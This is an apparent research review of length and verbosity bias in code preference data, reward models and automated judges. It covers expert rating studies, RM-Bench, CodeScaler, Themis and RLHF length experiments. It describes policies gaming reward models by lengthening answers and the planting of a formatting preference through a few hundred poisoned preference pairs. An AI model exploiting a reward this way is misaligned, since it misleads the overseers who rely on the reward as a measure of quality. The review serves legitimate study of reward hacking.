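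The most direct evidence on programs comes from *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* (Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues, 2026), which left out the surrounding prose. The researchers assembled 2,944 pairs of Python programs. The programs in each pair solve the same problem but differ on one of four axes: commenting, modularity (how far the code is divided into functions and classes), computational complexity and readability. The researchers hired 73 people with a degree in computer science and a background in software engineering. Three of them rated each pair on a scale from 0 (strong preference for one program) to 5 (strong preference for the other), with no neutral point.

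Length varies with at least one of the axes, although it was not an axis itself. For the commenting pairs, Mokhova and colleagues had a language model write heavily commented versions of existing programs that had few comments, then checked the results by hand. The share of lines that were comments rose by 26 percentage points on average. Adding seven comment lines to a 20-line program with none would raise the share by about that much and make the program about a third longer.

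Dividing a program into functions usually adds lines too, because each function needs a line to define it and at least one to call it. But the modularity score is a poor guide to length, because it divides the number of functions and modules by the number of lines. The class version of `word_counts` has three functions in 30 lines, or 0.10 functions per line, while the short version has one function in 8 lines, or 0.125.

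In the complexity pairs, one program needs less time or memory than the other as the input grows. Faster algorithms often take more code. In one pair, both programs find the longest sequence shared by two strings. The shorter program uses a recursive search, and the longer one stores intermediate results. The shorter program is too slow to be practical on all but tiny inputs, so an expert has good reason to prefer the longer one.

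Mokhova and colleagues report how far the experts disagreed by averaging the gap between each two ratings of a pair. In one example, a function for Fibonacci numbers comes with a few comments or with a comment at almost every step. One expert gave the heavily commented version a 5, and the other two preferred the lighter one and gave a 1. The three gaps are 4, 4 and 0, so the disagreement for that pair is 2.7. The averages for each axis were:

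| Axis | Pairs | Average gap between two experts |
|---|---|---|
| Commenting | 765 | 1.93 |
| Modularity | 706 | 1.81 |
| Complexity | 1,030 | 1.67 |
| Readability | 442 | 1.49 |

If experts had picked numbers from 0 to 5 at random, the average gap would have been 1.94. One expert's rating of comments would therefore have been little help in guessing another's. The experts may still have held firm views, since a mix of people who always want comments and people who never do would disagree at least as much.

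In discussing the results, Mokhova and colleagues do not say which side experts favoured on any axis, and readers cannot work it out from the averages. If 74% of ratings were 5 and 26% were 0, one side would have a clear majority, yet the average gap would be 1.92, almost exactly the figure for commenting. Such an extreme split is unlikely, because the paper describes the experts' ratings as more balanced across the scale than those of most language models. A moderate majority could still have favoured or opposed comments, but the experts cannot have had a strong, widely shared preference for heavily commented code.

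The written reasons are just as mixed. The researchers collected them only where an expert had a slight preference, and they print a handful. On a pair meant to test efficiency, one expert praised a version because its comments were more precise. Another preferred a short function for the greatest common divisor to one that also calculated unneeded coefficients, and called the longer one "more verbose and harder to maintain". Most of the other printed reasons concern speed on large inputs.

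The set-up may have made experts more critical of length than ordinary raters are. The interface labelled how the programs differed, for example that one used minimal commenting and the other extensive commenting. With these labels, raters are more likely to think about the comments themselves, whereas a rater who sees two unlabelled answers may just get the impression that one is more thorough. The experts also spent only about 40 seconds on each pair, which left little time to consider how easy a program would be to maintain.

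Before building the data set, Mokhova and colleagues surveyed 25 programmers, who generally agreed that project and company requirements affect choices on all four axes. The same person might want many comments in a library that strangers will use and almost none in a script they need for one afternoon. If a preference pair doesn't describe the project, the rater's choice reflects whichever project they imagined.

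### Language models on the same pairs

Mokhova and colleagues also gave the pairs to language models, which often stand in for human raters. They asked 13 models to choose between two descriptions, such as minimal and extensive commenting, and then between two programs that matched the descriptions. A consistent model that chose the description of minimal commenting would also choose the program with fewer comments.

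GPT-5 mini's two choices matched 25% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.5's 27% and Gemini 3 Flash's 35%. Guessing would have given about 50%. Some smaller models' choices matched much more often, but only because they kept choosing the option in the same position. Qwen3-8B's choices matched 90% of the time, yet it never stayed with the same program when the researchers swapped the order. Asking a model whether it prefers concise code is therefore a poor way to predict which program it will choose.

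Five of the models then rated every pair on the experts' scale, and most used the ends of the scale far more than the experts did. GPT-5 mini's ratings had about the same overall spread as the experts', except on commenting, but often differed from theirs on individual pairs. On commenting, its ratings were on average 2.31 points from the mean of the three experts' ratings, and Claude's were 1.71 points away. The mean of three ratings is easier to match than a single rating because it tends to lie nearer the middle of the scale. Claude's distance is therefore not evidence that it agreed with the experts better than they agreed with one another, even though two experts differed by 1.93 points. GPT-5 mini was further from the mean than the experts were from each other, which suggests that its ratings on commenting had little to do with theirs.

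In its explanations, GPT-5 mini sometimes argued for the shorter program when it was the worse choice. It strongly preferred a minimal greatest common divisor function that uses repeated subtraction to a more efficient one that did extra work. It also preferred bubble sort, a simple but slow sorting method, to a merge sort that it judged badly written. Mokhova and colleagues treat such cases as brittle reasoning based on superficial features. The cases show that a judge can favour short code as well as long code. They can't be used to estimate how often GPT-5 mini favours short code, because they come from 20 pairs that the researchers selected for disagreement between the model and at least one expert.

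### Reading code and using it

The experts in that study judged programs by reading them. Kabir and colleagues' participants could also run the code, and every one of them tested part of at least one answer. Running a program should reduce the influence of a persuasive explanation, because broken code fails however well the explanation is written, but it does not necessarily reduce the influence of length.

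Copilot Arena and BigCodeArena collect votes in conditions closer to real use. Copilot Arena shows programmers two completions in their editor while they work, and the one they accept goes into their own file. They have to read it and perhaps maintain it, so unnecessary lines make work for them that a paid rater never has to do. But a longer completion can also save more typing, and programmers may vote for it only because it finished the function while the other stopped halfway.

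In BigCodeArena, people vote after running the programs. This makes behaviour easier to judge, but voters may overlook the code. Someone who asks for a game and plays two versions will notice extra levels or a better menu, but not that one version has three classes where one function would do. If longer programs won such votes, the most likely reason would be that they did more. Padding that leaves behaviour unchanged wouldn't affect the votes unless people also read the source.

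AI agents now write many pull requests, which are proposed changes that a project's maintainers can merge or refuse. These are a harsher test of verbose code because maintainers have to look after what they merge, which gives them good reason to dislike needless code. But differences in merge rates by size would mostly reflect differences between tasks. A one-line correction to a document is easy to get right and approve, while a new feature needs hundreds of lines and gives reviewers many more things to object to. Small changes could be merged more often even if maintainers had no opinion about length. A stronger agent may also receive harder tasks, which would make its changes both larger and more likely to fail.

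In all three settings, task difficulty and model quality can each create a positive or negative correlation between length and success, unless the solutions being compared differ almost only in length.

### Longer programs or longer explanations

The NVIDIA data suggests that some of the extra length of preferred code answers may be in the prose around the code. Wang and colleagues removed the code blocks from the answers before counting Markdown formatting, so the counts cover only the prose. Preferred answers had 5.8 list items on average and rejected ones 4.4, a difference of 32%, compared with 14% for general questions. Preferred code answers also had 65% more bold text and more than twice as many headings, although headings were rare in both groups.

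Preferred answers to coding questions therefore probably contained more explanation, or at least more structured explanation. If a list item is about 80 characters long, the additional items account for about 110 of the 371 extra characters. The rest must be ordinary paragraphs, comments and lines of code, in unknown proportions.

Raters used words about length or detail in 38% of their written reasons for code and 31% of those for general questions. These words include "concise" and "short" as well as "detailed" and "thorough", so the percentages combine praise for short answers with praise for long ones. Wang and colleagues think the higher figure for code probably reflects their instruction about comments. If they are right, comments also account for some of the extra length.

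On this evidence, raters tend to choose longer answers to coding questions, and the case is strongest for longer explanations. It is next strongest for comments, but that preference may depend on instructions, since experts who compared comments directly were divided. The case that raters prefer longer executable code is weak. No study here asks raters to compare two equally clear programs that behave identically, one of them padded with needless checks or classes, and the one printed opinion that comes close favours the shorter program.

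Researchers could use the public NVIDIA data to narrow this down without collecting new ratings. Wang and colleagues already separated code blocks from prose to count the formatting. The same step would let researchers measure program lines, comments and explanation separately in all 8,857 code pairs, and a regression with a term for each would show which of them predicts the raters' choices.

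## Controlled tests of reward models and automated judges on code

Most reward models that researchers tested in 2024 scored a wrong program in an elaborate answer above a correct program in a plainer one more than half the time. Newer models do this less often. But these tests changed the explanation, formatting and comments together, so it is harder to tell how the length of the program itself affects the score.

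### Right and wrong programs in three styles

For the code part of *RM-Bench*, Liu and colleagues took exercises from HumanEvalPack, a collection of short programming problems. They had GPT-4o answer each exercise several times and checked the answers with unit tests. For each exercise with both correct and incorrect answers, they kept one of each, which left 228 pairs. Since GPT-4o wrote both answers in a pair, a reward model can't pick the correct one by detecting which came from a stronger model.

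Each answer comes in Markdown, detailed and concise versions, which gives nine comparisons for each exercise. The table shows how these divide into three levels of difficulty, with the average length of the code answers in tokens:

| | Concise wrong answer (488) | Detailed wrong answer (623) | Markdown wrong answer (658) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise right answer (503) | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| Detailed right answer (628) | Easy | Normal | Hard |
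| Markdown right answer (664) | Easy | Easy | Normal |

In the Easy comparisons, the right answer has the more elaborate style, and in the Hard ones the wrong answer does. A reward model whose scores didn't depend on style would do equally well at every level. One that always scored the more elaborate answer higher would get 100% on Easy and 0% on Hard.

Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, a general-purpose reward model with eight billion parameters, had the best overall average in 2024. This is how often it gave the right answer the higher score:

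| Kind of task | Hard | Normal | Easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 33.9% | 80.0% | 94.7% |
| Mathematics | 28.4% | 65.9% | 87.6% |
| Code | 30.7% | 56.9% | 75.9% |

When two code answers had the same style, the model picked the correct one 56.9% of the time, only slightly better than guessing. Its accuracy rose by 19 points when the correct answer had the more elaborate style and fell by 26 when the wrong answer did. Style therefore affected the score much more than correctness did.

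Other models had the same problem. Liu and colleagues list code scores for 36 models, and 32 of them did better on Easy than on Hard. Only four scored above 50% on Hard, and those four did worse on Easy. They also scored close to chance when the styles matched, so they probably just preferred plainer answers.

Some reward models are designed to separate length from quality by returning several scores. NVIDIA's Nemotron-4-340B-Reward scores each answer separately for correctness and verbosity. Ideally, lengthening an answer would raise only the verbosity score. On code and mathematics, however, the correctness scores for right and wrong answers overlapped heavily. The model still had the highest average on code, 59.4%, and its Easy and Hard scores were 20 points apart, less than half the gap for the Skywork model.

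### What changes when a code answer gets longer

A detailed answer is almost nine times as long as a concise one in chat, but only a quarter longer in code. One of the three Hard comparisons pairs a detailed right answer with a wrong one formatted in Markdown, and there the wrong answer is 5% longer.

The gap between the Skywork model's Easy and Hard scores was still 45 points for code, compared with 61 for chat. A small change in style can have such a large effect if the model can hardly distinguish working programs from broken ones, because even a slight preference for one style will then often decide the comparison.

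The styles differ in more than length. In one published example, the task is to round a number to the nearest integer, with halves rounded away from zero. The correct program has six lines in the concise answer and nine in the detailed one, because the detailed answer spreads a one-line conditional over four lines. The Markdown answer keeps the nine lines and adds four comments and a numbered list of steps. A low Hard score could therefore reflect a preference for explanation, comments, formatting or code spread over more lines, and the averages combine all of these.

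The wrong program in this example uses Python's rounding function, which turns 14.5 into 14. It has only four lines, not counting comments, because it leaves out the special case for halves. A preference for longer programs would therefore favor the correct one. A reward model could prefer longer answers without preferring longer code.

### Preferences in chat and in code

Part of the test compares models that differ mainly in their training data. The Tulu v2.5 series includes models with 13 billion parameters trained on different sets of preference pairs. Some are ordinary reward models. Others are language models trained with DPO, whose implicit reward can also rank answers. Their results on code were:

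| Preference data | Reward model, Hard | Reward model, Easy | DPO model, Hard | DPO model, Easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (rated conversations) | 43.9% | 57.9% | 57.3% | 46.5% |
| Stack Exchange (votes on answers) | 21.8% | 80.3% | 31.1% | 77.1% |
| Chatbot Arena (votes on chat models) | 15.5% | 83.9% | 17.7% | 85.1% |
| Nectar (rankings by a language model) | 55.4% | 44.0% | 19.9% | 85.1% |

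None of these eight models could reliably distinguish right code from wrong. Their accuracy was between 48% and 55% when the right and wrong answers matched in style. Those trained on votes from Stack Exchange or Chatbot Arena strongly favoured elaborate code answers, regardless of training method. This would be expected if voters on those sites tended to choose fuller answers, with or without good reason. Models trained on HH-RLHF or Nectar favoured either elaborate or simpler answers, depending on the training method.

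The reward model trained on Nectar also shows that a preference in chat need not carry over to code. On chat it strongly preferred elaborate answers, scoring 74.5% on Easy and 15.9% on Hard, but on code it slightly preferred plain ones. Another 13-billion-parameter reward model in the series, labelled "uf" for the data set UltraFeedback, shows a similar reversal. Liu and colleagues found that on code tasks it significantly prefers answers that contain only code. But the 70-billion-parameter model with the same label prefers elaborate code answers, scoring 72.1% on Easy and 33.0% on Hard. Developers would have to test each reward model on code directly, since its behaviour on chat is a poor guide.

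### Newer reward models

Zhu and colleagues ran the same test on later models, including CodeScaler, the reward model for code that they trained on test results. AceCodeRM is an earlier reward model for code, also based on test results. The Hard, Normal and Easy scores in this table cover chat, mathematics, code and safety together:

| Reward model | Average on code | Hard | Normal | Easy | Easy minus Hard |
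|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 8B (2024) | 54.5% | 46.6% | 74.7% | 89.0% | 42.4 |
| Skywork V2, 1.7B | 72.3% | 54.5% | 82.3% | 92.8% | 38.3 |
| Skywork V2, 8B | 73.6% | 67.0% | 85.5% | 91.8% | 24.8 |
| AceCodeRM, 7B | 66.9% | 62.2% | 74.4% | 79.9% | 17.7 |
| CodeScaler, 8B | 76.9% | 71.8% | 87.9% | 92.5% | 20.7 |

The newer of the two Skywork models with eight billion parameters scored 20 points higher than the older one on Hard, but less than three points higher on Easy. It is much better at choosing a right answer over a more elaborate wrong one, but the 25-point gap between its Easy and Hard scores means that style still affects its choices. Style affects the small Skywork model more, although that model is almost as accurate on code. AceCodeRM has the smallest gap but is less accurate than the newer Skywork models, so a small gap alone doesn't make a good reward model.

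Zhu and colleagues do not give separate Hard and Easy scores for code, so the gap on code may be wider or narrower than these figures. However, the larger Skywork V2 model is least accurate on code, which leaves more room for style to affect its judgments.

### A reward model trained on test results

To collect training pairs for CodeScaler, Zhu and colleagues trained a language model with GRPO on about 24,000 programming problems that had verified tests. They saved the eight answers the model wrote to each problem and discarded those from the first 100 of 250 training steps. From the rest they built 52,574 pairs, each with one passing program and one failing program. They also added pairs in which the rejected program solved a different problem, so that CodeScaler would learn to penalise irrelevant code.

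These labels came from tests, but the researchers built CodeScaler by further training Skywork V2, a model already trained on general preference data. Any preference for longer or more heavily commented code could be left over from that earlier training. The further training raised the Hard score on *RM-Bench* by 4.8 points and the Easy score by only 0.7, so it seems to have reduced the influence of style without removing it.

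CodeScaler is fairly good at recognising correct code. When Zhu and colleagues drew a passing and a failing program at random, the model scored the passing one higher 87.9% of the time. Passing programs scored 10.94 on average and failing ones 3.77. Within a group of answers to one problem, the highest-scoring program was correct about 80% of the time.

The researchers then looked at its mistakes, leaving out groups in which every program passed or every program failed. They compared each kind of mistake with cases in which CodeScaler had been right:

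| Mistake | Cases | Comparison | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A failing program got the highest score | 347 | Passing programs that got the highest score | Code 28% longer, 37% more algorithmic keywords, reasoning 38% longer |
| A passing program got the lowest score | 166 | Failing programs that got the lowest score | Responses half as long, with several functions 32% more often and recursion 18% more often |

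Zhu and colleagues conclude that CodeScaler gives higher scores partly for length and keywords, and that it scores concise programs too low. If they are right, a reward model can have a length bias in code even when its latest training data contains no human judgements, but the figures are weaker evidence than they appear.

### Difficulty as another explanation

The programs in each comparison come from different problems. Hard problems tend to need longer programs, and a reward model will probably make more mistakes on them. Suppose that programs for easy problems have 20 lines and programs for hard ones have 40, that half of the problems are hard, and that the reward model ignores length. If its top choice is right 90% of the time on easy problems and 50% of the time on hard ones, its right choices will average 27 lines and its wrong choices 37. The wrong choices would be 35% longer even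 without length bias, which is more than the 28% the researchers found.

Difficulty could also explain the other comparison. On an easy problem, seven of the eight programs might pass, so the lowest-scoring one would probably be a short program that passed. On a hard problem, most programs would fail, and the lowest-scoring one would probably be a long program that failed. Among the programs that scored lowest in their groups, those that passed would then be shorter than those that failed, regardless of how length affected the reward model's scores.

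The difference in reasoning length supports this explanation. CodeScaler scores only the code extracted from each answer, so longer reasoning could not have raised a score directly. Yet the reasoning behind wrong top choices was 38% longer, a bigger difference than in the code. Hard problems probably led the language model to write more reasoning and also made CodeScaler more likely to choose wrongly. Longer reasoning might also have produced longer code, which CodeScaler then preferred, but the averages aren't enough to tell these possibilities apart.

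The researchers measured the length of whole responses when they compared low-scoring programs. These responses can include reasoning that CodeScaler never saw, so the programs themselves may have differed in length by less than a factor of two. The passing programs that got low scores were also more likely to have several functions. Splitting code into functions usually makes it longer, so a simple preference for length would not explain those low scores.

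Zhu and colleagues also show two programs for the same problem, which removes the effect of the problem's difficulty. Given a row of black and white balls, the program must return the smallest number of swaps between neighbours that puts all the black balls on the right. The correct program goes through the row from left to right and, for each white ball, adds the number of black balls it has already passed. The other program goes from right to left, so it counts the swaps needed to put the black balls on the left. For a black ball followed by a white one, it returns zero instead of one.

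The correct program has 278 characters and scored 3.97, while the wrong one has 661 characters and scored 7.53. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, this gap gives the wrong program a 97% chance of being preferred, a far bigger error than the one in the Schrödinger's cat example.

However, the longer program contains no extra steps. Without its five comments, it has ten lines, the same as the shorter one. The comments account for most of the difference in characters, and longer variable names for some of the rest. If length caused CodeScaler's error here, it was the length of the comments. CodeScaler may also have failed to detect that the program solved the reverse of the problem, which is easy to miss when two programs look so alike.

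The researchers have published CodeScaler, so anyone could test these explanations by deleting the five comments and scoring the program again. A larger test could take thousands of passing programs and add comments, unused functions or redundant checks to each, one kind of padding at a time. Comparing each program with its own padded version would prevent difficulty from affecting the result. A higher score after adding an unused function would be direct evidence of a bias toward verbose code.

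### Judging which version is easier to maintain

Tests can show that a program works, but not that it is better written than another working program. *Themis* (Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš, 2026) takes preference labels for this from the history of software projects. If a programmer rewrites part of a file to make it easier to read and the maintainers merge the change, the new version counts as preferred and the old one as rejected.

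To build a benchmark this way, the researchers searched GitHub for single-file changes made between June 2019 and January 2021, keeping those that maintainers had merged and nobody had reverted. They used several language models to check that each change had one clear purpose, and a language model to write an instruction that both versions of the code could answer. Because people wrote the code in these pairs, a reward model can't succeed by recognising the style of a particular language model.

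Maintainers may merge a change without preferring every part of it or having a strong view about its length.

The full benchmark also draws on existing data sets and has about 8,900 pairs in eight programming languages. Of these, 1,499 concern readability and maintainability. Paul and colleagues tested more than 40 existing reward models on it, along with their own. Some of the results were:

| Reward model | Correctness | Readability and maintainability |
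|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 87.7% | 75.5% |
| Skywork V2, 8B | 87.3% | 75.1% |
| CodeScaler, 8B | 87.4% | 73.5% |
| Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 88.8% | 65.8% |
| AceCodeRM-7B | 82.5% | 59.4% |
| Themis-RM-8B | 91.8% | 86.1% |

Paul and colleagues call existing reward models largely unusable for judging qualities other than correctness, such as efficiency and security. For readability, this seems too harsh for the best models, which agree with the maintainers about three times in four. The description fits AceCodeRM better, since its 59% agreement is not far above guessing.

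A reward model does not learn much about readability from correctness alone, so a developer can't expect a reward for passing tests to produce concise, maintainable code. One version of the researchers' eight-billion-parameter model, trained only on correctness pairs, was right on 90.3% of the benchmark's correctness pairs but only 62.3% of its readability pairs. CodeScaler also scored 1.4 to 2.3 points lower on readability than the Skywork model it started from at each of the three sizes tested.

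Accuracy on readability does not measure length bias, though. Making code more readable may shorten it by removing repetition, or lengthen it by adding comments and splitting long functions. A reward model that gets a quarter of the pairs wrong might be failing on those where the more readable version is shorter, or its errors might be unrelated to length. Researchers could test this by comparing its accuracy on pairs where the more readable version is longer with its accuracy on the rest.

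In about two thirds of their training examples, Paul and colleagues also included a prompt naming the single criterion, such as readability or security, on which one version was better. With the criterion named, the eight-billion-parameter model judged 86.1% of the readability pairs correctly, compared with 82.1% for a version trained without such prompts. The prompts helped, but most of what the model learned about readability came from the pairs themselves.

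The results also raise doubts about older tests of reward models on code. Many of these use HumanEvalPack, the source of the code exercises in *RM-Bench*. Paul and colleagues report that reward models now do so well on it that it no longer distinguishes good models from weaker ones. Existing models did considerably worse on correctness pairs from real software changes. A reward model that rarely scores an elaborate wrong answer to a short exercise above a correct one might make that mistake more often with code from a large project, where errors are harder to find.

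### Automated judges and superficial changes

An automated judge writes its verdict as text, often with a score out of five or ten. Paul and colleagues tested several reward models that work this way, giving them one program at a time to score. Choosing at random would give 50% accuracy on the pairs. R3-Qwen3-14B, for example, reached 56.8% on the correctness pairs but only 25.0% on the readability pairs, and LMUnit, which has 72 billion parameters, reached 11.8% on readability.

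These models probably often gave both programs the same score, which the benchmark counted as an error, rather than scoring the worse program higher. The researchers attribute part of the weakness to the low resolution of scores written as text. A conventional reward model can separate two programs by a hundredth of a point, whereas a judge that gives both eight out of ten does not rank them.

Coarse scores could hide a slight length bias that pairwise comparisons could expose. If a judge scores the short and long versions of `word_counts` separately, it might give both an eight. If it has to choose between them, even a faint preference for comments could decide the choice, which would enter the training data as a clear win for the class version.

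One way to test a judge is to change a program without changing what it does. Moon and colleagues (2025) study how superficial changes of this kind, including padding a program with needless code, bias judges of code. A judge scoring only correctness should give the padded version the same score as the original, but one scoring overall quality should give it a lower score. An unchanged quality score would mean that the judge fails to penalize verbosity, even though it doesn't reward it.

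Training on test results seems to make reward models harder to fool. Paul and colleagues gave several reward models pairs of right and wrong programs altered with various tricks meant to mislead a judge. The eight-billion-parameter Skywork V2 model chose the right program about 57% of the time. CodeScaler, which started from that model, was right 72% to 75% of the time, depending on the programming language. The largest Themis model, with 32 billion parameters, reached 81% to 83%. The results combine all the tricks, so they do not show how much of the improvement concerns length.

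Judges may also favour longer answers because they often contain more information, a quantity that Hu and colleagues call "information mass" in their account of length bias. In the longer `word_counts`, a comment that repeats the next line adds characters but almost no information, while the description at the top adds a little. If judges favour information, a comment explaining why the function splits text at spaces should raise the score more than one that only says that it does. A policy would then get less reward for padding than for useful detail, but padding could still raise the score if the judge mistook repetition for information.

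A policy trained on data sets such as CodeUltraFeedback, whose labels come from a language model, can learn that judge's preferences. If the chosen answers in CodeUltraFeedback were longer than the rejected ones, that would be evidence of the judge's preferences, not programmers'. A judge's views on comments can differ greatly from experts' views, as the ratings from GPT-5 mini showed.

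## What happens to length when models are trained on a reward

Language models usually write longer answers after training on a reward model, but the size of the increase varies widely. When NVIDIA trained the same starting model on three different reward models, one more than tripled the length of the answers, another increased it by 10% to 26%, and the third left it about the same or slightly shorter. Like most figures in this area, these count the whole answer, so the added length could be in the program, the explanation or both.

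### Reward from longer answers

Early RLHF researchers noticed that answers got longer and mostly dismissed this as a side effect of the training algorithm. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (*A Long Way to Go*, 2023) asked how much of the improvement in reward came from length. They used PPO to train seven-billion-parameter Llama models on three data sets, each with its own reward model. In WebGPT, people compared long answers to general questions. Stack contains answers to technical questions from Stack Exchange, the network that includes Stack Overflow, ranked by users' votes. RLCD contains conversations in which a language model wrote both answers, with a prompt that made one worse.

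A model's average reward can rise even if none of its answers improves for its length. Suppose that a reward model gives 0 to answers of about 100 tokens and 1 to answers of about 200. If a policy writes the longer kind 40% of the time before training and 90% of the time afterwards, its average reward rises from 0.4 to 0.9 through length alone. To separate this effect, the researchers sorted answers into groups 20 tokens wide and compared the rewards before and after training within each group. They then averaged these differences, giving more weight to groups with more answers:

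| Data set | Tokens before training | Tokens after training | Reward gained | Reward gained at equal length | Share gained at equal length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 | 230 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 2% |
| Stack | 203 | 257 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 53% |
| RLCD | 59 | 94 | 0.94 | 0.25 | 27% |

Longer answers accounted for almost all of the gain on WebGPT but just under half of it on Stack. Singhal and colleagues suggest two reasons for the difference. One is that the starting model's technical answers were already close to the output limit, so they had little room to grow. The other is that a reward model may be able to learn from more than length in technical answers. If the first reason is right, answers on Stack would have grown by more than the observed 27% with a higher limit.

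The 2% for WebGPT is a rough estimate, because few answers after training were as short as those before it. The researchers therefore repeated the training with a KL penalty three times as strong, which kept WebGPT answers to an average of 120 tokens. The pattern was similar, with the share gained at equal length being 15% for WebGPT, 57% for Stack and 19% for RLCD.

A higher reward at equal length doesn't necessarily mean higher quality. A reward model that gives higher scores to bold text or a confident tone would also produce such a gain.

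### A reward for length alone

Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that ignores everything except length:

reward = 1 − |length / target − 1|

With the 250-token target used for Stack, a 250-token answer gets a reward of 1 and a 125-token answer gets 0.5. A 375-token answer also gets 0.5, so the formula doesn't encourage endless output. The targets for WebGPT and RLCD were 156 and 120 tokens.

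A set of automated judges, designed to simulate human preferences, compared the trained models' answers with those of the starting model on 500 prompts per data set. The table gives the share of comparisons that the new answers won, with their average length in tokens in brackets:

| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on the reward model | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
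| Training on length alone | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| Training on length alone, without a KL penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| No training, longest of eight answers | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

Training on length alone did as well as training on the reward model, within the one or two points of error expected from 500 comparisons. A preference for long answers among the judges can't fully explain this. On RLCD, picking the longest of eight answers produced longer text than training on length did, but won only 52% of comparisons, compared with 64% for training on length. The researchers suggest that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive padding, which the starting model would rarely write, and so pushed the trained model towards more descriptive answers. A model rewarded only for length may therefore also write somewhat better answers.

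On Stack, all four methods produced answers of about 250 tokens and won 57% to 59% of comparisons. The reward model rewarded features of technical answers besides length, but those features did not raise the win rate. The judges may have responded mainly to length, or the other features may not have made the answers much better.

### Changing only the preference data

The clearest evidence of cause comes from a run in which Singhal and colleagues changed the preference pairs but kept the same starting model and algorithm. They removed pairs from the Stack data until the longer answer was chosen half the time at every size of length difference. The correlation between length and reward fell from 0.55 to −0.09. A policy trained on the new reward model wrote answers averaging 148 tokens, compared with 257 under the original reward model and 203 before training. The judges preferred its answers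 to the longer ones 57% of the time.

On technical questions, the imbalance in the preference data seems to have caused the growth, and removing it made answers shorter than they were before training. Balancing the data did much less on the other data sets. On RLCD, the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.62, and answers still grew from 59 tokens to 82. On WebGPT, the balanced reward model agreed with people only 52.6% of the time, little better than guessing, and the researchers do not report training a policy with it.

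The imbalance they removed was not large. In the original data, the longer answer was chosen in 55.7% of WebGPT pairs, 59.6% of Stack pairs and 63.1% of RLCD pairs. Yet the WebGPT reward model, trained on the smallest imbalance, had the strongest correlation between length and score, at 0.72. To find out why, the researchers tracked the gap between the two scores in each pair over several rounds of training. For most pairs the gap stayed near zero, which suggests that the reward model learned little from them. Where the gap was large, the model usually scored the longer answer higher, even when people had chosen the shorter one. A reward model that can't learn why people preferred most answers may rely on length, because length is easy to detect and the longer answer is chosen slightly more often than not.

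Stack is the closest of the three data sets to code, but Stack Exchange answers often mix code with explanation, and the researchers counted the tokens of the whole answer. The 54 tokens that training added on average could hold the short `word_counts` function or two or three sentences of prose. Voters on the site may also prefer long answers because they explain a solution well, even if those voters don't want the solution itself to be longer.

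### Planting a preference with a few hundred pairs

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, took the opposite approach and added a preference that the data didn't have. They started with pairs from UltraFeedback, whose labels come from GPT-4, and deleted those with bold text or lists. They then added a small number of pairs in which the two answers were identical except for this formatting, always marking the formatted answer as chosen. The table shows how often the resulting reward models preferred the formatted answer in 200 test pairs of the same kind:

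| Planted pairs, as a share of the data | Preferred bold text | Preferred lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

The data set had at most 71,600 pairs, so 0.70% is at most about 500 pairs. That was enough to move a reward model from almost no preference for lists to preferring them more than three-quarters of the time.

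The researchers next trained policies on these reward models. In the first experiment, a Llama model with eight billion parameters wrote five answers to each of about 59,000 prompts. Each reward model picked the best and worst answer to each prompt, and the researchers used DPO to train a policy on the resulting pairs. All four policies used more bold text and lists than the starting model, which already used plenty of both. The policy whose reward model had a planted preference for bold text used more of it than the policy whose reward model was trained without planted pairs. But that second policy also used more formatting than the starting model, so deleting formatted answers from its reward model's data had not made the reward model neutral.

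Repeated training had a stronger effect. In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues started from a less heavily trained model and compared one round of DPO on 60,000 prompts with three rounds on 20,000 each, in which the current policy wrote new answers for every round. The policy trained in three rounds used about as much formatting after its first round as the single-round policy, and much more after the later rounds. PPO, which collects new answers throughout training, also produced more formatting than the single round of DPO.

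The researchers explain that a policy that keeps trying new answers finds more efficient ways to exploit the reward model. Their method also replaced the reference model after each round, so the penalty limited how far the policy could move in each round but not over all three. If every round reached its optimum under the same reward, three rounds would be equivalent to one round with β divided by three.

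Zhang and colleagues measured the share of answers containing bold text or a list, not the length of answers. Their result also depends on removing every other formatted answer first, so that nothing in the data contradicted the planted pairs. Length is harder to isolate because every answer has one. Comments are also common, so a few hundred pairs favouring them would have to compete with thousands of others. It would probably be easier to plant a preference for something most programs lack, such as a check for `None`.

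### Three reward models and one starting model

Wang and colleagues show how a preference that nobody planted can affect a much larger model. They trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which has 70 billion parameters, separately on three reward models. Their English reward model learned from the general, science and code pairs of *HelpSteer3-Preference*, and their multilingual reward model from the pairs in other languages. The third was an older NVIDIA reward model. The table gives the average length of the whole answer in characters on three sets of test prompts:

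| Model | MT Bench | Arena Hard | WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1,828 | 3,020 | 3,790 |
| Trained on the English reward model | 6,920 (+279%) | 10,203 (+238%) | 13,133 (+246%) |
| Trained on the older reward model | 2,310 (+26%) | 3,558 (+18%) | 4,154 (+10%) |
| Trained on the multilingual reward model | 1,830 (+0.1%) | 2,946 (−2.5%) | 3,607 (−4.8%) |

Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the preference data. The length gap between preferred and rejected answers was wider in the three English subsets than in the multilingual one. In their account, the English reward model learned to favour longer answers, and the policy exploited this by writing answers far longer than those in the data. Results on *RM-Bench* fit this account. Each reward model picked the right answer about 85% of the time when both answers were concise. When the wrong answer was more detailed,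 accuracy fell to 59.8% for the English model but only to 78.3% for the multilingual one.

The older reward model lengthened answers far less than the English one, even though style influenced it the most of the three on *RM-Bench*. Its score on the Easy comparisons was 44 points above its score on the Hard ones, compared with 21 points for the English reward model and 6.5 for the multilingual one. *RM-Bench* compares answers of up to several hundred tokens, whereas the policy trained on the English reward model ended up writing several thousand characters more than before. A reward model might score a detailed answer above a brief one and still give a very long one a low score. A test on ready-made answers can therefore detect a bias without predicting how much it will change a policy's answers. Each policy also trained on prompts from its own reward model's data, and this may account for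 part of the difference.

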